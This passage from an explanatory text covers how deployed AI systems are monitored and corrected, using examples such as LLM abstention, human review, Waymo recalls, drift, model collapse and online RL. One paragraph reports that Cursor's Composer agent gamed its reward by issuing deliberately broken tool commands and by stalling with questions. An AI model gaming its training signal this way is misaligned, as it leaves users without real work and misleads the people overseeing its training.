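Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that the wording of the prompt affected how often they declined to answer far more than the target did. At a target of 75 percent, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When the prompt included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the target from 50 to 90 percent hardly changed that rate. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged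 0.04. A high rate of abstention is therefore not evidence that a model is weighing its chance of error against the penalty.

Larger models do seem to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended much more on its calibrated confidence than on how hard the questions were. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77 percent. Some purposes need a much lower threshold, and others need a higher one, such as the example that requires 99 percent.

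The developer can instead have ordinary software compare the model's estimate with the threshold c/L. Raising the required confidence then can't lead to more answers, but the estimate itself is no better. When Moon calibrated such a filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the filter did worse at the 75 percent target than giving the model the "I abstain" line.

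### Do people improve the decision?

So far the handover rule has assumed that the person who receives a case always gets it right. If people prevent only a share d of the errors, a handover is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

In the $500 example, a reviewer who catches half of the errors raises the threshold from 1 to 2 percent.

People are most useful when they have information the system lacks, like the observer who knows that Meehl's cinema-goer has broken his leg. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they did, 90 percent of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent outperformed it, and some evidence suggests they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. In *Discretion in Hiring*,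 Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who more often overrode the results of a job test ended up with worse hires.

Overrides worked better in a child welfare office that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault made the office's software display some incorrect risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about each family to compare with the score.

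In all three studies, people could override the algorithm whenever they chose. In a handover, the system selects which cases people decide, so a judge who overrides too often might still do well on a few cases that the algorithm handles badly. But a person who receives an unfamiliar case with no additional information has little advantage over the algorithm.

### Attention in repetitive review

Reviewers also have to stay alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

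Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. If a person reviews all 1,000 and misses errors at the higher rate, three harmful actions get through. If a detector first selected 20 actions that included all ten harmful ones, the reviewer would miss errors at the lower rate, and fewer than one would get through on average. These figures may not apply to approving an agent's actions, which differs from searching images, but they illustrate how a large number of harmless cases can make review less effective.

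Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, made this argument about AI agents in a June 2026 interview with The Register. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, which is stronger than Brandwine's own statement that human review "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He expected people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions to do a good job at first but a poor one before long, and compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. At an Amazon conference in 2017, he had already spoken about how such shortcuts become normal.

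Brandwine offered experience and analogy, not measurements. Amazon also sells software for running agents, so it benefits if customers require fewer human approvals. Even so, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from its cloud business AWS, recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions. It reserves approval for these because people who have to review every action start approving them reflexively. It advises companies to record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards, and to relax the review of a type of action only once those records support doing so.

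Putting a person between an AI agent and a website does not always stop the agent's errors, as an incident at Amazon shows. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's statement that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. In an internal note, Amazon then promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, though it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

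### When every car asks at once

Driverless taxis routinely hand questions to people. When the right move is unclear, a Waymo car's software can send a question to a person at a remote centre, who answers it or suggests a path. The software keeps driving the car, so one person can help many cars, provided they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and others in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

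According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked and created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. The cars had encountered dark signals before, and the company says that the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

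Suppose five people answer requests from a fleet of cars, and each request takes one person a minute. At the normal rate of 100 requests an hour, they are busy a third of the time. If 300 cars send requests within ten minutes because of a power cut, the team needs an hour to answer them all, and the last cars wait about 50 minutes. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to staffing, because one unusual event can affect the whole fleet.

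A queue also changes the handover rule, because the cost of help includes the wait. If being stuck in an intersection raises that cost from $5 to $50, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1 to 10 percent. A car that applies the usual threshold during a power cut asks for help too often. The company can also reduce the cost by having cars wait at the kerb.

Waymo's account doesn't include how many requests arrived, how long cars waited or how many people were answering, so outsiders can't tell whether more staff would have been enough. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote help system treats each car separately.

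Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help in the next power cut. It would not help in an emergency where each car faces a different problem, or in one that disables the mobile network the cars use to request help.

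## Correcting a system from what happens after release

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed how its cars respond to regional outages. Most companies that keep a learning system in use correct it in a similar loop. They log each case and find out what the right answer was. They watch for drift, a gradual distribution shift after release, and retrain the system when the errors become too serious. They test the new version on old and new cases, release it to a few users before everyone else, and check that the problem is gone.

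The log has to contain enough to replay a case. If it records that a car drove on but not what its cameras saw, engineers can't test whether a new version would have stopped.

### Detecting drift

Suppose a spam filter normally misclassifies 5 percent of messages, and each week staff label a random sample of 1,000. The company sets an alarm at 71 errors, about three standard deviations above normal, because chance alone will rarely produce that many in a week. If the true error rate jumps to 10 percent, the alarm almost certainly goes off in the first week. If it rises to only 6 percent, the alarm has about an 8 percent chance of going off each week, and takes 12 weeks on average. Adding up the excess errors over several weeks detects small changes sooner.

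A severe failure in a small group is just as hard to see. If the error rate for 1 percent of the messages rises from 5 to 80 percent, the overall rate rises only to 5.75 percent. To notice the failure, the company has to track that group separately, which requires someone to have thought of the group beforehand.

When the right answers aren't available yet, a company can still compare the new inputs with the old ones, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. This detects covariate shift but misses a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. It also raises false alarms, since a month of emails about a football tournament may differ from earlier emails without causing the filter to make any mistakes.

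### How soon the outcome arrives

Weather forecasts are easier to check than most other predictions, so forecasters get unusually good feedback. If a model forecasts rain for Thursday, instruments measure how much falls that day, whether or not anyone acted on the forecast.

| Prediction | When the outcome arrives | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain on Thursday | On Thursday | Rain in places without instruments |
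| An applicant will repay a three-year loan | Up to three years later | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| A patient can safely go home | Days to years later | What would have happened in hospital, and what happened to patients who went elsewhere |
| A car can safely enter a lane | Within seconds | Near misses that nobody noticed |

If a fault causes ten wrong decisions a day, the company makes about 30 of them before it can see the first bad result when outcomes take three days to arrive, and about 11,000 when they take three years.

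Late outcomes can also distort the training data. Suppose a bank made 1,000 three-year loans a year ago, and 100 of the borrowers will eventually default, half of them in the first year. Nobody has finished repaying yet. If the bank includes only loans whose final outcome is known, its data will contain 50 defaults and no repayments, a default rate of 100 percent. The bank can avoid this by recording the other 950 loans as still in good standing after 12 months and estimating the risk of default for each month separately.

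A bank can also use an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first three months. But if it introduces a three-month payment holiday, nobody can miss an early payment, and the sign no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones.

### Approving a few cases at random

Waiting does not help with selective labels, because a bank never gets a repayment record for an applicant it refused. The bank can observe some of the missing outcomes by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse.

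Suppose the bank receives 100,000 applications and refuses 40,000. As in the earlier example, 10 percent of the approved applicants default, so the default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. The bank now lends to 800 of the refused applicants, or 2 percent, chosen by lottery. If 240 of them default, the rate among refused applicants is about 30 percent, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The rate for all applicants is then 18 percent, give or take 1.3 points.

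If the bank loses $4,000 on each default and earns $500 on each repaid loan, the 800 lottery loans cost it $680,000. The bank can reduce this cost by giving applicants with a very high predicted risk a smaller chance of selection, as long as it keeps every chance above zero and records it. In training, the bank weights each lottery loan by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a loan with a 2 percent chance represents 50 refused applicants.

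The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, does something similar. Its ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns, so it also audits a random sample to learn about the rest. The method has narrower uses in medicine. No hospital should choose at random which asthmatic patients with pneumonia to send home, but doctors can run a randomised trial when they don't know which of two treatments is better.

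### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank's forecast can affect whether a borrower repays, unlike a rain forecast, which doesn't affect the rain. If the bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky, the higher payments may push some of them into default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, in a paper of that name.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once people use that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if

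θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ*)

In words, θ* is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data gives θ* again, so it is a fixed point of the loop.

Suppose 6 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.4 points because the bank charges more interest. If θ is the predicted default rate in percent, the actual rate is 6 + 0.4θ. A bank that first predicts 20 percent observes 14. It retrains, predicts 14 and observes 11.6, then predicts 11.6 and observes 10.6. With further retraining, the predictions approach 10 percent, where the predicted and actual rates match because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

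At this point the monitoring looks perfect, since the bank predicts 10 percent and 10 percent default. But the predictions cause four of those ten percentage points. If the bank predicted zero and charged everyone the lowest rate, only 6 percent would default. The average squared error would also be smaller, at 0.06 instead of 0.09, so the stable model is not the most accurate one. Retraining never finds the better policy, because each round takes the current borrowers' behaviour as given.

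Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to the shape of the loss function. In the example the response is 0.4, and any value between 0 and 1 would also lead to convergence. If each predicted percentage point added 1.2 percentage points to the default rate, a prediction of 20 percent would lead to 30, then 42, and the predictions would keep rising.

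A prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient will develop a severe infection, and the nurses prevent it by treating the patient early. The log then records the warning as a false alarm. A model retrained on such cases learns that the warning signs are harmless, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was.

### Training on a model's own output

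The feedback loop can also train a system on its own decisions as if they were facts. If nobody opens the spam folder, legitimate messages that the filter puts there remain labelled as spam, and the next version learns to repeat the mistakes.

Developers collect training text from the web, which includes text written by earlier language models. Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. Rare cases disappear first in this process, which they call model collapse.

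Rare cases can disappear permanently when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose one kind of event makes up one in 1,000 cases, and each generation learns only from 1,000 cases that the previous one produced. The first sample has a 37 percent chance of missing that kind, and if it does, no later generation can recover it. The chance that the kind has disappeared is about 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten. When each sample comes from the world instead, a later sample can still include a rare case that an earlier one missed.

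Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared what happens when each generation's output replaces the earlier data with what happens when it is added to them. In linear regression, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size. This is because the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data by generation n, so its noise adds about 1/n² as much error as the first batch, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches that limit. Small language models and image generators also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

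The reply is convincing but incomplete. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less degradation when they kept 10 percent of the original data, so a developer who keeps the original record has little reason to expect a total collapse. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about 2026, and developers still need new text from people or some way of checking what models write.

### Updating a product from its users

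Users of a program can supply that check as they work. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company turned these choices into rewards. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

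0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The company released a version, collected the responses and used them for the next update, a cycle of about two hours at that time. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

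Acceptance is also what the training rewarded, so the figures don't show that the resulting programs were better. Someone may accept an edit and delete it an hour later.

Cursor used the same approach in 2026 for Composer, its coding agent, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the agent gamed the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding attempts with broken tool commands, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing much less and changed the reward. Counting questions alone would not have revealed the problem, because asking is often right when an instruction is unclear.

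### New lessons that erase old ones

Frequent updates carry another risk, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Suppose a simple program sets how hard a car brakes, from 0 (no braking) to 1 (a full stop). It adds a weight a if there are traffic cones and a weight b if there are road workers. In the old data, cones and workers always appear together and the car should stop whenever they are present, so training has settled on a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

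The company now collects new cases in which someone has stored cones beside an open road, and the right answer is 0. Training on these cases alone lowers a to 0 but leaves b unchanged, because none of them contains a worker. The car then handles stored cones correctly but brakes at only half strength for a real road crew.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The program could have kept both lessons, because setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives the right answer in every case. It lost the old one because the new data didn't penalise forgetting it. If the company mixes old cases into the training, the program finds weights that suit both. If there is too much old data to repeat in full, the company can replay a sample or penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

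Smaller changes to a model also make it forget less. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the KL divergence between a model's old and new answers on the new task predicted how much it forgot. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts changed its answers less than imitation did and caused less forgetting.

None of these methods guarantees that the system keeps every old skill, so the loop includes a test on old cases. That test needs to include the rare ones too, because a sample of ordinary traffic might not contain any road crews.

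### The school-bus recall

An update can make a driverless car lose a behaviour even without forgetting in any of its neural networks. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the company's cars began to drive on too early after an update.

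The software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The rule and the new predictions each made sense alone, but their combination caused a fault that had not appeared before.

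Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped school bus and then passed it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, a formal notice of the repair it had already made. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

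Eight weeks passed between the first known case and a repair on every car. A lender could not have learned the outcome of a loan in that time. Confirming that the repair worked, the last step of the loop, took much longer.

### Floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. The mistake was therefore in how the car responded to the water it had detected. That day Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May, while it was still developing a permanent repair.

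A restriction like this brings the cases that arise in use closer to those the system can handle, but it works only if the company can predict where the bad cases will occur. SFist (2026) reported that two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

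Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles and changed the software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. The company also expanded what its remote staff could do for a car inside a zone. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

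### Whether the repairs held

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the school-bus repair, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo completed the repair in November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

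The agency's statement establishes that cars kept passing buses after the repair, but not how much the repair helped, and a query is not a finding that it failed. The faulty software had been in wide release for about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the ten months after. Most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total count confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. It also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

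The later incidents may also have had other causes. The recall fixed one fault, in which the car passed a bus while trying to get out of its way. A car could pass a bus for other reasons, such as failing to see the stop arm, and a test of the repaired fault would not reveal them. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes.

Confirming a fix for a rare failure takes many encounters. If the faulty software passed one in every 500 stopped school buses, then by the rule of three, 1,500 encounters without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the new rate is lower. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 15,000 such encounters.

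The freeway repair failed more visibly. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the incidents of 18 May. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too.

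Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they appear to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet. The freeway filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had been receiving the information it needed until a moment earlier. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November.

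### A good average and repeated failures

Over the same period, Waymo's overall safety record was very good. According to Waymo, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier amounts to 841 fewer crashes over 270 million miles. That implies about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Waymo also found that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers.

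The closed-lane incidents hardly affect such a comparison. None of the eleven in October and November injured anyone, so they add nothing to the count. Even if one in ten such incidents caused an injury, eleven of them would add about one crash to the 185, and the reduction would still be 82 percent. Most road injuries come from common situations, such as rear-end collisions, so a car can prevent many of them even if it mishandles every closed lane.

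But the average describes the risk to everyone on the road, whereas the people working behind the cones bear most of the risk from this one fault. Failures in a fleet also cluster, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, as the seven in the Bay Area did on one day, while a human driver may well read correctly a row of cones that the previous driver misread. The cars can go on making the mistake until the company changes the software or keeps them away from cones.

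The average may not cover freeways properly. A version of Waymo's safety page from March says the human crash rates it uses are for surface streets. The 82 percent figure is strong evidence about city driving, where the regulator took no action, but much weaker evidence about what a car will do at a closed freeway ramp.

### Simulating rare events

Engineers can test a repair without waiting for another closure by rebuilding a recorded incident in a simulator and varying the spacing of the cones, the light, the traffic and the position of the workers. In February 2026, Waymo described the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data for scenes the company's cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

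Simulation separates two quantities that road testing measures only together:

failures per mile = how often the situation occurs per mile × how often the car fails in it

Suppose the logs contain one closure with badly placed cones per million miles, and the car fails in 200 of 10,000 simulated versions of that closure, or 2 percent. The estimated rate is then one failure per 50 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that by driving alone, the company would need 150 million miles without a failure. It can also use the simulator to compare the old and new software on the same 10,000 closures, and add the failures to the training data.

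The first factor still has to be measured in the real world, because a simulator can generate scenes with elephants but can't establish how often a car will meet one. The estimate of the second is only as good as the simulated scenes. If the simulated police officers always stay in view, the car will pass every test of hand signals and still make the mistake that led to the November recall. A simulator trained on recorded driving may also be least realistic in situations that are rare in its data.

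To simulate a situation, engineers also have to think of it, or at least of the conditions that produce it. Waymo's flood incident came two months after the company announced a simulator that could generate extreme weather. After a failure, engineers can use a simulator to generate thousands of variations of it, which makes simulators particularly useful for checking repairs. They can then compare the simulator's predictions with later incidents on the road to find where the simulator itself needs correcting.
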